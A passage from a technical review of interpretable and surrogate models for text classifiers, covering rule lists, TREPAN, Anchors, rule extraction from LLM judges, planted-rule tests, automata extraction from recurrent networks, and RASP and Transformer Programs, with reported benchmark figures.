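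Another argument for readable models is that they help people improve the data. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from data that included free-text repair tickets. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Interpreting the results and reprocessing the data helped much more, and the most accurate models in the end were small ones with meaningful features. Ordinary benchmarks would not measure this benefit because they keep the data fixed.

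Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to expect accurate readable models. She defines the "Rashomon set" as all the models whose accuracy on a given dataset is close to the best. Many quite different models often fit limited data about equally well, so this set may be large. A large and varied set probably contains some models that a simple model can approximate well, and the simple model may then belong to the set too. In the toy corpus, for instance, rule sets that use "great" and "fun" are equally accurate, and so are several trees. Rudin presents this as a theory and suspects that large sets are common in practice. The weakest step is from many accurate models to at least one simple one, because a thousand neural networks trained from different starting points could be equally accurate without any short rule set coming close.

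Studies of tables mostly support her. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared seven kinds of generalised additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tables. An additive model learns a separate curve for each column, such as age, and adds up the results, so a person can inspect each curve. After 68,500 runs, Kruschel and colleagues concluded that tables involve no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, reviewed 143 papers with 430 datasets and found that neither method consistently performed better, though neural networks tended to do better on larger datasets and on those with more predictors. Text usually has thousands of possible predictors, so it resembles the cases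 that favour neural networks.

In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin and her co-authors also acknowledge that accuracy almost always trades off against sparsity, especially in extremely small models. This matters a lot for rules and trees, because a rule set is readable only if it is fairly short, while an additive model with 20 curves may count as interpretable without being sparse. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 tables and found that those designed to produce sparse models took significantly longer to train.

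### Whether the argument carries over to text

In *Demystifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off*, Atrey, Brundage and colleagues (2025) tested the trade-off by predicting the one-to-five-star ratings of Amazon reviews. They used 10,000 reviews from each of four product categories, with equal numbers for each rating, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The table averages their results over the categories.

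| Model | Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VADER (hand-written rules and word scores) | text | 28.4% |
| Logistic regression | word weights | 50.5% |
| Support vector machine | word weights | 50.7% |
| Neural network | word weights | 50.8% |
| BERT | text | 54.6% |

The middle three rows support Rudin's argument. Given the same word weights, the opaque models were hardly more accurate than logistic regression. BERT did about 4 points better, and its lead over logistic regression ranged from 2.0 to 5.8 points by category. This suggests that reducing the reviews to word weights lowered accuracy, rather than using a transparent formula.

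The size of BERT's lead is uncertain. This version of BERT had already been trained to rate other product reviews, which probably helped it. But Atrey and colleagues first removed punctuation and common words from the reviews. Lists of common words often include "not", so BERT may have lost some of the information it uses best. VADER's low score is weak evidence about learned rules, because people wrote its rules for social media and Atrey and colleagues only stretched its scores to fit a five-star scale.

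Logistic regression is also harder to read on text than on a small table. Atrey and colleagues rated it almost as interpretable as VADER, partly because they counted it as having three parameters, but a model with a weight for every word and every rating would have thousands. *Can Metafeatures Help Improve Explanations of Prediction Models* makes this point about linear models of text, and adds that it is difficult to replace an opaque model with rules when many features matter, because so many rules are needed.

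Kumar and colleagues' test on economics abstracts shows that a very short rule list loses accuracy. They included CORELS, with at most two conditions per rule and λ = 0.01.

| Learner | 50 training abstracts | 750 training abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| CORELS | 16.0% error | 13.3% error |
| SLIPPER | 17.7% error | 8.4% error |
| CLIPPER (raw text) | 13.2% error | 6.9% error |

CORELS did slightly better than SLIPPER with 50 abstracts but much worse with 750, probably because the penalty kept it from adding rules for less common words. Kumar and colleagues also limited its search to 10,000 steps, so it may not have found the best list even by its own criterion.

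Other results suggest that some of the accuracy gap on text comes from poor search. On the spam and review datasets, CLIPPER was much more accurate than SLIPPER even when both could test only for words, so SLIPPER missed much better rules that it could have expressed. This supports Rudin's warning against judging a whole class of models by one greedy learner, although CLIPPER also draws on a language model's knowledge of English.

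Better features can also close the accuracy gap. RuleNN matched an opaque network on contracts but not on short questions. The hand-written dictionaries for contracts resemble the "meaningful features" in Rudin's argument. For most raw text, a person or a model has to create such features first.

A model can be both accurate and partly readable if a neural network supplies the inputs to a readable final step. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes such a model for tables. Each prediction is a weighted average of the training labels, and a person can inspect the weights. The model's accuracy on 55 datasets was 82.9%, within 0.2% of an opaque model's. But a neural network determines which training examples count as similar, and the weights don't show why. An ACT tree has the same limitation when a language model answers its questions, so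 its high accuracy on film reviews doesn't show that a fully readable model could do as well.

For now, the evidence supports Rudin's argument on text mainly where individual words or expert dictionaries carry most of the information, as with news topics and contracts. On SST2, none of the readable models described here came within 8 points of BERT. A better one may exist, since nobody has searched all short rule sets over words and phrases, but the Rashomon argument doesn't guarantee it. Rudin proposes requiring organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. For text, the report would also need to include the readable model's size and whether a neural network computes any of its predicates.

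## Rules fitted to the behaviour of an opaque text model

An organisation that finds readable models too inaccurate can keep its neural model and fit a readable surrogate to the neural model's answers. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Collect texts, or generate them.
2. Run the opaque model on each text and record its answer.
3. Fit rules or a tree to these answers instead of to human labels.
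4. Measure fidelity on other texts.

None of these steps requires access to the model's internals, so the procedure also works on a commercial model that only answers queries. Fidelity, the share of texts on which the surrogate and the model agree, can be misleading when one answer is rare.

Suppose that a filter flags 10 texts in 100. The rule "never flag" agrees with it on the other 90, so its fidelity is 90%, although it explains nothing about which texts the filter flags. A rule that flags eight of the ten, plus four others, has a fidelity of 94%, only 4 points higher. The F1 score separates the two rules better because it leaves out the texts that neither flags:

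$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{texts both flag}}{2\times\text{texts both flag}+\text{texts only one flags}}$$

"Never flag" has an F1 of 0, and the other rule has an F1 of 0.73. But if a filter flags 90 texts in 100, "always flag" has an F1 of 0.95. The safest practice is to report the scores of both "always flag" and "never flag" on the same texts.

### Querying a network to grow a tree

An ordinary tree learner runs short of data near the bottom of the tree because every test divides the remaining examples. A surrogate tree can avoid this problem because the opaque model can label as many new examples as the learner generates. Craven and Shavlik used this idea in TREPAN, published in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996).

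TREPAN replaces the labels of the training examples with the network's answers. At each node, it generates more examples that satisfy every test on the path to that node, until the node has at least 1,000 examples, and looks for the test that best separates the network's answers. A test can require at least m of n conditions to hold. One such test can express the 11-word majority vote, which takes 924 leaves in a tree that tests one word at a time.

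TREPAN next expands the node with the highest value of

$$\text{share of examples that reach the node}\times(1-\text{fidelity at the node})$$

For example, a node that 10% of examples reach with a fidelity of 0.5 scores 0.05, so it comes before a node that 40% reach with a fidelity of 0.9, which scores 0.04. In the experiments, the trees stopped growing at 15 tests. The table gives results in percent for four tasks, none of which involves text. C4.5 is a standard tree learner that used the original labels.

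| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.8 | 94.1 |
| Promoters (DNA sites where gene copying starts) | 90.6 | 84.4 | 87.6 | 85.7 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1 | 90.3 | 91.4 | 92.4 |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2 | 89.2 | 90.8 | 95.9 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every task, so training on the network's answers worked better than training on the original labels alone. But on the promoters task, the tree agreed with the true labels more often than with the network. The tree and the network disagreed on 14.3% of examples, and because there are only two classes, exactly one of them was right each time. Given their accuracies, the tree must have been right on about 60% of the examples that the network got wrong. So although the tree classifies well, it does a poor job of explaining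 the network's mistakes, which are often what people want explained.

TREPAN also draws each feature's value independently, based on how common that value is in the training data. With text, this would produce many documents that contain "Hong" without "Kong". The tree would then have to fit the network's labels for these documents.

### Anchors: a rule for one prediction

A short tree can't follow a large text model everywhere, so Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, explained one prediction at a time. An anchor is a rule that is true of the text and nearly guarantees the model's answer, whatever the other words are. For a text x, a model f and a rule A, they define

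$$\text{precision}(A)=P_{z\sim D(\cdot|A)}[f(z)=f(x)],\qquad \text{coverage}(A)=P_{z\sim D}[A(z)=1]$$

Here D is a distribution of variants of x, and D(·|A) contains only the variants that satisfy the rule. For text, the method makes variants by replacing words with others of the same part of speech, favouring those with similar meanings. It looks for the rule with the highest coverage among those whose precision is at least 95%.

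One of their examples is "This movie is not bad", which a neural network labelled positive. The search starts with an empty rule and tries adding each word. Suppose, for illustration, that keeping "not" preserves the positive label in 70% of variants of the sentence, keeping "bad" does so in 40%, and keeping any other word does so in about 50%. The search has to estimate these percentages by running the network.

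To save queries, the method treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit, the problem of finding the best of several slot machines with few pulls. At each step, it tests one more variant for the rule with the highest estimated precision and one for whichever other rule has the highest upper confidence bound. It stops when the second rule's upper bound is at most 0.1 above the first rule's lower bound. Clearly worse rules such as "bad" soon stop being tested, so most queries go to the rules that are close to the best.

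The search then extends the surviving rules by another word. Suppose "not AND bad" preserves the label in 97 of 100 variants. This isn't enough to accept the rule, because the Wilson lower bound, which RuleChef also uses, is only 0.92. If the rate stays the same over 1,000 variants, the bound rises to 0.96 and the rule qualifies. Anchors uses a different confidence bound but the same reasoning. It also keeps up to ten candidates at each stage, so one poor early choice doesn't ruin the search.

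An anchor is easier to apply than a list of word weights. LIME, an earlier method by the same researchers, fits a weighted sum to the model's answers on variants of a text. For this sentence it gives "not" a positive weight, so a reader might wrongly assume that "not" also counts as positive in "not good". The anchor applies only when both of its words are present. In a user study, this clear boundary helped people predict models' answers.

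Anchors can also expose a model that ignores most of its input. When a question-answering system replied "dog" to a question about a photograph of a dog, the anchor was the single word "What". The system gave the same reply to "What floor is featured in this picture?"

The guarantee covers only the variants that the method generates, not the reviews that people write, and coverage is likewise a share of variants. Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on unseen real data only for tables. Average precision there ranged from 93.4% to 99.7%, while a single anchor covered between 1.1% and 28.6% of the rows. Choosing anchors that overlap little raised the total coverage, and on one dataset ten of them covered about half of the rows. An anchor for a case near the model's decision boundary may have to list almost every feature, and it then explains little beyond the fact that the case was close.

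### Rules over the words that matter to a network

Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2018), in *Rule induction for global explanation of trained models*, wanted rules for a whole text classifier. Their network sorted newsgroup posts into space, medicine, electronics and cryptography, using 30,346 word features. They built the surrogate as follows:

1. For each post, compute how a small increase in each word's value would change the network's score for the class it predicted.
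2. Multiply this by the word's value and keep only the sign: 1 if the word supports the prediction, −1 if it counts against it, and usually 0 if it is absent.
3. Keep the 1,000 most important words.
4. Run RIPPER on these signs to predict the network's answers, one class at a time.

The average F1 across the four classes was 0.80, with a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.69. Many rules for the space class are single words such as "orbit". The rules for electronics are longer, and one requires the presence of "used" and the absence of eight words that would suggest other classes, including "key" and "medication".

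The counts printed beside the electronics rules show the problem with plain fidelity. The rules matched 264 of the 411 posts that the network assigned to electronics, and 34 posts that it did not. They agree with the network on 89% of all posts, but a rule that never predicted electronics would agree on 74%. Their F1 is 0.75. The reported precision and recall match these counts, so the researchers apparently scored the rules on the same posts they used to fit them. Fidelity on new posts could be lower.

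A reader also can't apply some of the rules to a text. The first electronics rule requires "just" to have the value −1 and "use" to have the value 1, and finding these values requires the network's own calculations. The signs also depend on which class the network predicted, so the conditions already contain some information about the answer they are supposed to explain.

RIPPER's results also varied with its settings and random seed. Sushil and colleagues compared the best rule set for each class with others whose F1 was within 1% of the best set's. On average, these sets gave the same answer on 94% to 97% of posts, but only 50% to 79% of their rules matched exactly. People who read different sets would therefore learn noticeably different accounts of the network, and would have little reason to prefer one set over another based on fidelity.

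### Rules for language models used as judges

Many developers now use language models to judge other texts, for example to flag harmful requests. Single words often make poor conditions in rules for this task, since a word like "kill" is harmless in a question about computer processes. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) therefore fits rules whose conditions are short descriptions of a text's content.

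The method begins with local explanations, which cover individual verdicts. In one example, a judge wrongly flagged as harmful a question about cutting the heads off fish for cooking. A separate language model proposed reasons for each possible verdict, and LIME identified the words that had influenced the judge, such as "cut off" and "cooking". A language model then removed any reasons that these words didn't support. The resulting explanation was that the question was harmful BECAUSE of cutting off heads and distressing imagery, DESPITE the culinary context and the genuine inquiry.

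A program called GloVE then combines many such explanations:

1. It makes each reason a node in a graph, with reasons for "harmful" in one group and reasons for "harmless" in another.
2. It draws an arrow from every BECAUSE reason to every DESPITE reason in the same explanation.
3. It groups similar reasons, and a language model suggests labels for each group. A checking program picks the label that follows from the most reasons in the group.
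4. It merges those reasons into one node and keeps their arrows.
5. After several rounds, it turns each node u into a rule of the form "IF u DESPITE v₁, v₂, …", where the v's are the nodes that its arrows point to.

A rule with a DESPITE part fires only if u and at least one of the v's are present. This is a strange reading of "despite", because a rule that mentions mitigating context wouldn't fire on a violent request without any, and another rule would have to cover that request.

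Gajcin and colleagues tested two judges, Granite Guardian and LlamaGuard, on seven datasets of harmful and borderline requests. The baseline was GELPE, which finds locally important words and fits a decision tree to them. For Granite Guardian, GloVE's fidelity was higher on six datasets and equal on the other, with an average of 0.85 against 0.52. The results for LlamaGuard are less clear:

| Dataset | GloVE fidelity | GELPE fidelity | GloVE F1 | GELPE F1 |
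|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| BeaverTails | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| HarmBench | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| OpenAIMod | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| SafeRLHF | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| XSTest | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.08 |

On BeaverTails, GELPE's tree comes close to "never flag". GELPE and GloVE have the same fidelity there, but GELPE's scores imply that its tree and the judge both flagged only about 3 texts in 100, compared with about 31 for GloVE. The high scores on AgentHarm, HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests are hard to interpret without knowing how often the judge flagged those texts. If it flagged nearly all of them, "always flag" would have done about as well as either method.

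Gajcin and colleagues also altered the texts, for instance by pasting unrelated content around them. On OpenAIMod, this lowered Granite Guardian's accuracy by 29 points, while the accuracy of GloVE's rules rose by 4. Gajcin and colleagues count this as robustness. That would be useful if the rules were meant to replace the judge, but it is a defect in an explanation of the judge, because the rules didn't predict the judge's changed answers. The rules and the judge must have disagreed on roughly a third of the altered texts.

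### Testing rule extraction on planted rules

Researchers usually don't know which rule a language model follows, if any, so they can't check whether a surrogate has found it. *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?* (Sovrano, 2025) avoids this problem by adding known rules to a test system. A language model first rated thousands of topics related to climate, health and gender equality from 1 to 5 on 11 properties, such as how common or positive each topic was. The system then asked the same model to explain each topic, and a program added an instruction to the prompt only when the ratings met a chosen condition. For example, it requested several paragraphs if a topic scored at most 2 for "common" and at least 3 for "positive".

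The extraction method sees only the ratings and measurements of the explanations, such as length, reading difficulty and subjectivity. One existing method, RuleFit, grows many trees, turns their paths into rules, and fits a weighted sum that drops most of the rules. Sovrano's RuleSHAP adds information from SHAP, which estimates each feature's importance by averaging its effect over many combinations of the other features. RuleSHAP uses these estimates to choose which features the trees test, and again when it selects rules by minimising

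$$\frac12\sum_i\Big(v_i-\sum_j w_j\,r_j(u_i)\Big)^2+\alpha\sum_j\frac{|w_j|}{\rho_j+\varepsilon}$$

Here vᵢ is a measurement of explanation i, such as its length, and rⱼ(uᵢ) is 1 if rule j fires on the topic's ratings. Rule j has weight wⱼ, and ρⱼ is the average importance of its features, so rules about important features get a smaller penalty. The small constant ε prevents division by zero.

Sovrano planted 14 rules, each pairing a condition with the measurement it affects, in each of five GPT and Llama models. The table shows how often the top-ranked rule exactly matched the planted one.

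| Planted condition | RuleFit | RuleSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| One property | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Two properties joined by "and" | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Includes separate ranges, such as a rating of 1, 3 or 5 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| All | 0.31 | 0.57 |

A plain decision tree never found the exact rule. Sovrano also measured whether each method's top rule applied to the right topics, using the Matthews correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The median was 0.76 for RuleSHAP and 0.75 for RuleFit, even though RuleSHAP recovered the true rule almost twice as often. This is some of the clearest evidence that agreement in behaviour isn't enough to identify the right rule.

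An auditor still faces a long list even with RuleSHAP, which extracted between 943 and 2,316 rules per model. Real behaviour may be more complicated than the planted conditions. The method can also only find rules about properties that someone thought to rate.

On models with no planted rules, RuleSHAP found regularities such as GPT-4o writing longer and simpler explanations of common topics. For Llama 3.1 8B, the effects of such rules had the same direction on unseen topics 97% of the time. Sovrano then used one rule to pick 173 topics on which this model tended to be subjective. When told to write objectively about them, the model's subjectivity score fell from 0.53 to 0.15. This is a practical use for the rule, but the same instruction would probably make most explanations less subjective, so the drop doesn't confirm why the model was subjective on those topics. Linking a rule to the model's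 mechanism requires intervening on its neurons. *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich, 2026) does this, with RuleSHAP as a starting point.

### Rules that a model states about itself

Researchers can also ask a language model directly for the rule behind its answers. Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) tested this in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, using strings of five words and simple rules such as "contains the word 'lizard'". The models were given labelled examples, classified new strings, and were then asked to state the rule. Some test strings had changed capitals, misspellings or translated words, to check that a model's behaviour matched the rule.

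On the three rules that each model classified best, GPT-3 classified 99% of ordinary strings and 90% of altered ones correctly, but stated the rule correctly only 7% of the time. GPT-4 classified 100% and 93% correctly and stated the rule correctly 72% of the time. After training on one-word labels, GPT-3 classified both kinds of string with over 90% accuracy for ten rules, but stated none of the rules correctly in 200 attempts. After further training on correct statements, it still never stated seven of the ten correctly. Training on the labels may have damaged its ability to write explanations, but the result still shows that a model can behave according to a simple rule without being able to state it.

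These models are old, and current ones would surely score much higher, but a high score would be hard to interpret. The prompt contains the labelled examples, so a model could infer the rule from them as an outsider would, without access to how it classified the strings. Sherburn and colleagues therefore call a correct statement of the rule necessary but not sufficient for a faithful self-explanation.

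A pilot experiment in *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026) suggests that stronger models have a subtler version of this problem. A frontier model had to infer private exceptions to a public rule from a set of records. It decided 347 of 360 difficult cases correctly, and the rules it stated were 96.9% accurate over every valid input. But two calls with identical input gave the same answers on the test cases while stating rules that disagreed on 450 other inputs. The test cases can't show which stated rule, if either, describes how the model decided. The experiment used only six calls, so it doesn't establish how common this is.

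Targeted changes to the input give a stronger test. *Can a Cacheable Decision Model Follow Rules?* (2026) describes a model that must apply a rule given in its input. The researchers used pairs of situations that differ in one condition, which changes the correct action. After training on such pairs, the model got both situations right 98.7% of the time, up from 30%. They still decline to call this rule-following, because the model might have learned typical patterns of decisions without using the rule. To find out, they propose keeping the situation fixed and changing only the rule. This test could apply only in part to rules a model states about its own behaviour, because editing the stated rule doesn't change the rule inside the model.

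### Equal answers and unnatural texts

The main objection to all these methods is that different mechanisms can produce the same answers. Sherburn and colleagues point out that a model which seems to test for "lizard" might actually test for either "lizard" or "zyrpluk", an invented word. Only a test containing "zyrpluk" would reveal the difference. They reply that a simple rule which holds on many kinds of altered text is more likely than an odd one that happens to agree with it. This is reasonable for invented words, but weaker when the alternatives are all plausible, as with the rule sets for newsgroup posts, or when a model combines many small cues and follows no short rule.

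Another reply is that some users don't need to know how the model works. A moderator who wants to know which posts a filter will block can use a surrogate that predicts the filter's decisions well, provided that future posts resemble the test posts. A developer who wants to repair the filter does need to know how it works, because changing a condition in the surrogate doesn't change the filter.

More varied texts can separate more mechanisms, but altered texts may be unlike real ones. A network may respond to scrambled sentences in ways that never arise in use, and a surrogate fitted to those responses would describe that behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that their altered images, such as a beagle's face underwater, were unrealistic, but argue that the images still showed what the network didn't need in order to answer "beagle". For text, they keep the variants closer to real sentences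 by substituting similar words. Sovrano goes further and replaces each artificial combination of ratings with that of the most similar real topic.

Staying close to real data can leave it unclear which words the model uses. If "Hong" and "Kong" always occur together, no real text can separate their effects. A text with only one of them could, but that is the kind of text the objection is about. The choice between the words hardly matters for predicting the model's answers, since a rule using either word makes the same predictions on real text. It does matter for explaining the mechanism, and a researcher with access to the network can settle it by changing the internal signal from each word separately.

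## Converting a whole sequence model into an automaton or program

Most surrogates treat a text as a collection of features, whereas a neural language model processes it as a sequence. Some researchers have therefore tried to convert whole sequence models into forms that also process sequences, such as automata and programs. Most of these methods use the network's internal workings as well as its outputs.

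### Learning an automaton from a recurrent network

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that corresponds to a regular expression. Each symbol it reads moves it to a state, and its final state determines whether it accepts the sequence. A recurrent neural network works similarly, except that its state is a long list of numbers. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) uses L*, a 1987 algorithm, to extract automata from recurrent networks.

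L* uses two kinds of query. A membership query returns the correct label for one sequence. An equivalence query checks a proposed automaton and, if it is wrong, returns a counterexample, a sequence the automaton mislabels.

Suppose that a network accepts every string of a's and b's that doesn't contain "aa". L* starts with membership queries for the empty string, "a" and "b". The network accepts all three, so L* proposes an automaton with a single state that accepts everything. The equivalence query returns the counterexample "aa". L* now also checks what happens when "a" follows each string:

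| String | Network's answer | Answer with "a" added | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty), b, ab | accept | accept | 1 |
| a | accept | reject | 2 |
| aa, aaa, aab | reject | reject | 3 |

Strings with the same pair of answers share a state. The new automaton has three states and is correct.

Weiss and colleagues answer a membership query by running the network on the string. Equivalence queries are harder because nobody can test infinitely many strings, so they approximate them with a second, cruder automaton built from the network's internal states, which initially treats all of those states as one. When the two automata disagree on a string, the researchers check how the network classifies it. If the L* automaton differs from the network, the string is a counterexample. Otherwise, they divide the internal states more finely and compare again. Every counterexample therefore shows a real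 error in the L* automaton, but agreement between the two automata doesn't prove that either matches the network.

The method recovered seven standard test languages over 0 and 1, each in under two seconds. It recovered exactly the intended automaton for 36 of 54 networks trained on random languages. An older method, which divides each number in the network's state into equal intervals, often produced automata with over 60,000 states.

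The counterexamples were sometimes more useful than the automata. One network trained to recognise simple email addresses made no mistakes on 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples, but within 1.6 seconds the search found that the network wrongly accepted "25.net". After 400 seconds, the last automaton proposed had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training examples. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent what this network had learned.

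Later work, such as *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023), applies extraction to natural language tasks. An automaton extracted with L* is still a surrogate for the network. The network's internal states help find counterexamples, but the evidence that the finished automaton matches the network is their agreement on many strings.

### Regular expressions as trainable networks

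Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Cold-Start and Interpretability*, work in the opposite direction and turn handwritten regular expressions into a recurrent network. One expression finds questions about distance among queries to an airline information service:

```
$* (how (far | long) | distance) $*
```

Here `$` stands for any word and `*` for any number of repetitions. An equivalent automaton needs only three states, for "nothing found yet", "just read how" and "match found".

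The network's state is a list of the number of ways to reach each state of the automaton. For "how far is Oakland airport", the list starts as (1, 0, 0), becomes (1, 1, 0) after "how" and (1, 0, 1) after "far". The last number shows that the expression has matched. Each word x has a matrix T[x] of zeros and ones that lists the moves it allows, and reading the word means multiplying by this matrix:

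$$h_t=h_{t-1}\,T[x_t]$$

This is also a simple recurrent network, so the researchers can train it on labelled texts. They approximate the matrices with smaller ones to limit the number of parameters, and add pretrained word vectors so the network can also use their information about related words.

Before training, the network was almost as accurate as the original expressions: 86.5% against 87.0% on the airline queries, 62.0% against 64.4% on question types, and 93.0% against 93.2% on spam. Jiang and colleagues report that the network often remains interpretable after training and that they can convert it back into regular expressions. Interpretability is no longer guaranteed, as it was at the start, because training replaces the zeros and ones with other values. *Neuralizing Regular Expressions for Slot Filling* (Jiang, Jin and Tu, 2021) extended the approach to marking pieces of information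 within a sentence.

### RASP and what transformers can express

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, process all positions in a text in parallel and pass information between them through attention. In 2021, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations mirror these steps. Attention corresponds to `select`, which marks pairs of positions that meet a condition, followed by `aggregate`, which collects values from the marked positions. Other operations work on each position separately, like a transformer's feed-forward layers.

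Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, give a RASP program that reverses a sequence. In simplified notation, it is:

```
length = aggregate(select(token == end marker), position)
target = length - position
output = aggregate(select(position == target), token)
```

For "abc", with a start marker at position 0 and an end marker at position 4, the length is 4. At position 1 the target is 3, so the output there is "c". The same three lines work for a sequence of any length.

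Tracr, a compiler from 2023, converts RASP programs into transformer weights. Theorists have also translated transformers into logic. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that a logic with majority quantifiers ("for most positions") can express any transformer with limited numerical precision. C-RASP, a version of RASP that produces only counts and yes-or-no values, can express strictly less than this logic but seems to be a better guide to what transformers learn in practice. According to one conjecture, if a short RASP program solves a task, a transformer trained on short inputs will also handle longer ones, an ability called length generalisation.

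These results don't explain any particular trained model. The translations into logic usually produce one formula for each dimension of the network's internal state, and a single dimension rarely has a clear meaning. Even if a short program can solve a task, a trained transformer may solve it differently.

### Transformer Programs

Friedman and colleagues restricted the transformer before training so that it would always convert into a readable program. A Transformer Program stores information in separate named variables, and each attention head reads a fixed set of them. In the main kind of head, a rule gives one value to look for in each case, and the head copies information from the nearest position that has this value. A feed-forward layer is a lookup table with two inputs. During training, the network uses mixtures of the possible choices, and the training procedure gradually sharpens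 each mixture until it can select a single option. The finished network converts directly into Python code that computes the same function, so it is a self-explaining model.

Friedman and colleagues tested seven small tasks on sequences of at most 8 or 16 symbols and scored each output symbol separately. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, trained new programs for the same tasks and also counted how often the complete answer was correct. In the table, the complete-answer results come from Lee and colleagues and everything else from Friedman and colleagues.

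| Task | Correct symbols | Lines of code | Lines after pruning | Correct complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a sequence | 99.8% | 1,893 | 713 | 99.8% |
| Count each symbol's occurrences | 100% | 324 | 160 | 100% |
| Count the symbols that are equally frequent | 98.4% | 1,309 | 423 | 97.5% |
| Sort | 99.8% | 1,503 | 635 | 100% |
| Rank symbols by frequency | 75.7% | 1,880 | 666 | 16.5% |
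| Check one kind of bracket | 99.3% | 9,975 | 892 | 98.6% |
| Check two kinds of bracket | 99.1% | 5,406 | 733 | 95.8% |

The ranking programs often got most of an answer right but rarely all of it. In Lee and colleagues' own tests, the best one got 82.9% of the symbols right.

Friedman and colleagues also trained programs on text. For finding names of people, places and organisations in news reports, the program's F1 score was 76.1, compared with 70.5 for a standard transformer and 66.2 for a baseline that gives each word its most common label. Accuracy on four classification tasks was also close to that of the standard transformer:

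| Dataset | Word counts | Standard transformer | Transformer Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC (question types) | 74.8% | 88.6% | 85.6% |
| Film reviews | 77.8% | 77.2% | 77.9% |
| Subjective or objective sentences | 92.6% | 92.3% | 93.0% |
| AG News (4 topics) | 89.6% | 91.7% | 90.8% |

The word-count model did about as well as the others on film reviews and subjectivity, so these tasks hardly test whether a program can use context. The standard transformers were also small, and only their word vectors were pretrained.

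Transformer Programs did worse on longer sequences and larger vocabularies, trailing standard transformers by over 50 percentage points in the hardest setting. The main problem seems to be training rather than what the programs can express. When trained to reverse sequences of up to 16 symbols, a two-layer network got only about 24% of the symbols right. The researchers then set its attention heads and the inputs of its lookup table by hand to match the three-line solution, and trained the rest. Two of three runs reached 99.9%, and the other reached 80.8%.

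### Reading a program of several hundred lines

The finished code can be hard to understand. Friedman and colleagues examined a sorting program of about 300 lines and found a collection of heuristics rather than the single method a person would have written. One attention head, for example, attends to a 1 when filling early positions and to a 4 when filling later ones. The researchers suggest reading programs for more complex tasks as sets of separate features.

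Individual faults can still be easy to trace. A program from Lee and colleagues that counts how often each symbol occurs passed every test in a random sample. A formal verifier then found that when the input was seven copies of the symbol 4, the program output 6 at every position. The code showed that the program counted to seven correctly but had no label for 7, because no training example had needed one. The researchers added examples with higher counts and retrained five networks, and all five were correct on all 335,922 possible inputs.

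The ranking task was much harder to explain. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the correct answer is 4, 3, 1, but the program returned 4, 4, 1. The researchers traced the second symbol to a single correct count:

| Contribution to the score | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything else | 15.894 | 15.797 |
| The count of 4s | −8.584 | −1.445 |
| Total | 7.310 | 14.353 |

This explains one mistake, but the whole program has over 2,000 lines and 96 learned components, and Lee and colleagues did not work out its full algorithm. They also found that a program extracted partway through training can be much less accurate than the network it came from. For addition, one network with mixed choices got 90.5% of complete answers right, while the code extracted from it got 14.2% right.

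### Decompiling an ordinary transformer

Huang and colleagues worked with small transformers of the GPT-2 type that they had trained in the standard way. Their method has three steps:

1. Rewrite the whole transformer as a program in D-RASP, a version of RASP designed for this purpose.
2. Remove the parts of the program that have little effect on the output.
3. Replace the remaining tables of numbers with simple named operations where possible.

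The rewriting relies on the fact that a transformer adds the output of each component to a running total at every position. The total starts as the sum of a vector for the token (the symbol at that position) and a vector for the position. When an attention head compares positions i and j, it multiplies two such sums:

$$(Et_i+Pp_i)^\top Q^\top K\,(Et_j+Pp_j)$$

Here t and p indicate the token and the position, E and P convert them into the network's internal vectors, and Q and K are the head's weights. Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms, one of which is

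$$t_i^\top\,(E^\top Q^\top K E)\,t_j$$

The middle matrix has a row and a column for each vocabulary symbol, so a reader can look up how strongly an "a" attends to a "b", which is impossible with the network's original weights. D-RASP gives each of these terms its own line and does the same in later layers, with a separate variable for every route information can take through the network.

Layer normalisation rescales the running total by an amount that depends on the input, so the total no longer splits neatly into terms. Huang and colleagues assume that replacing layer normalisation with a fixed scaling changes the output negligibly. They prove that if the replacement is exact, the D-RASP program computes the same function as the transformer. In practice, they fit the fixed scaling and check how often the outputs still match.

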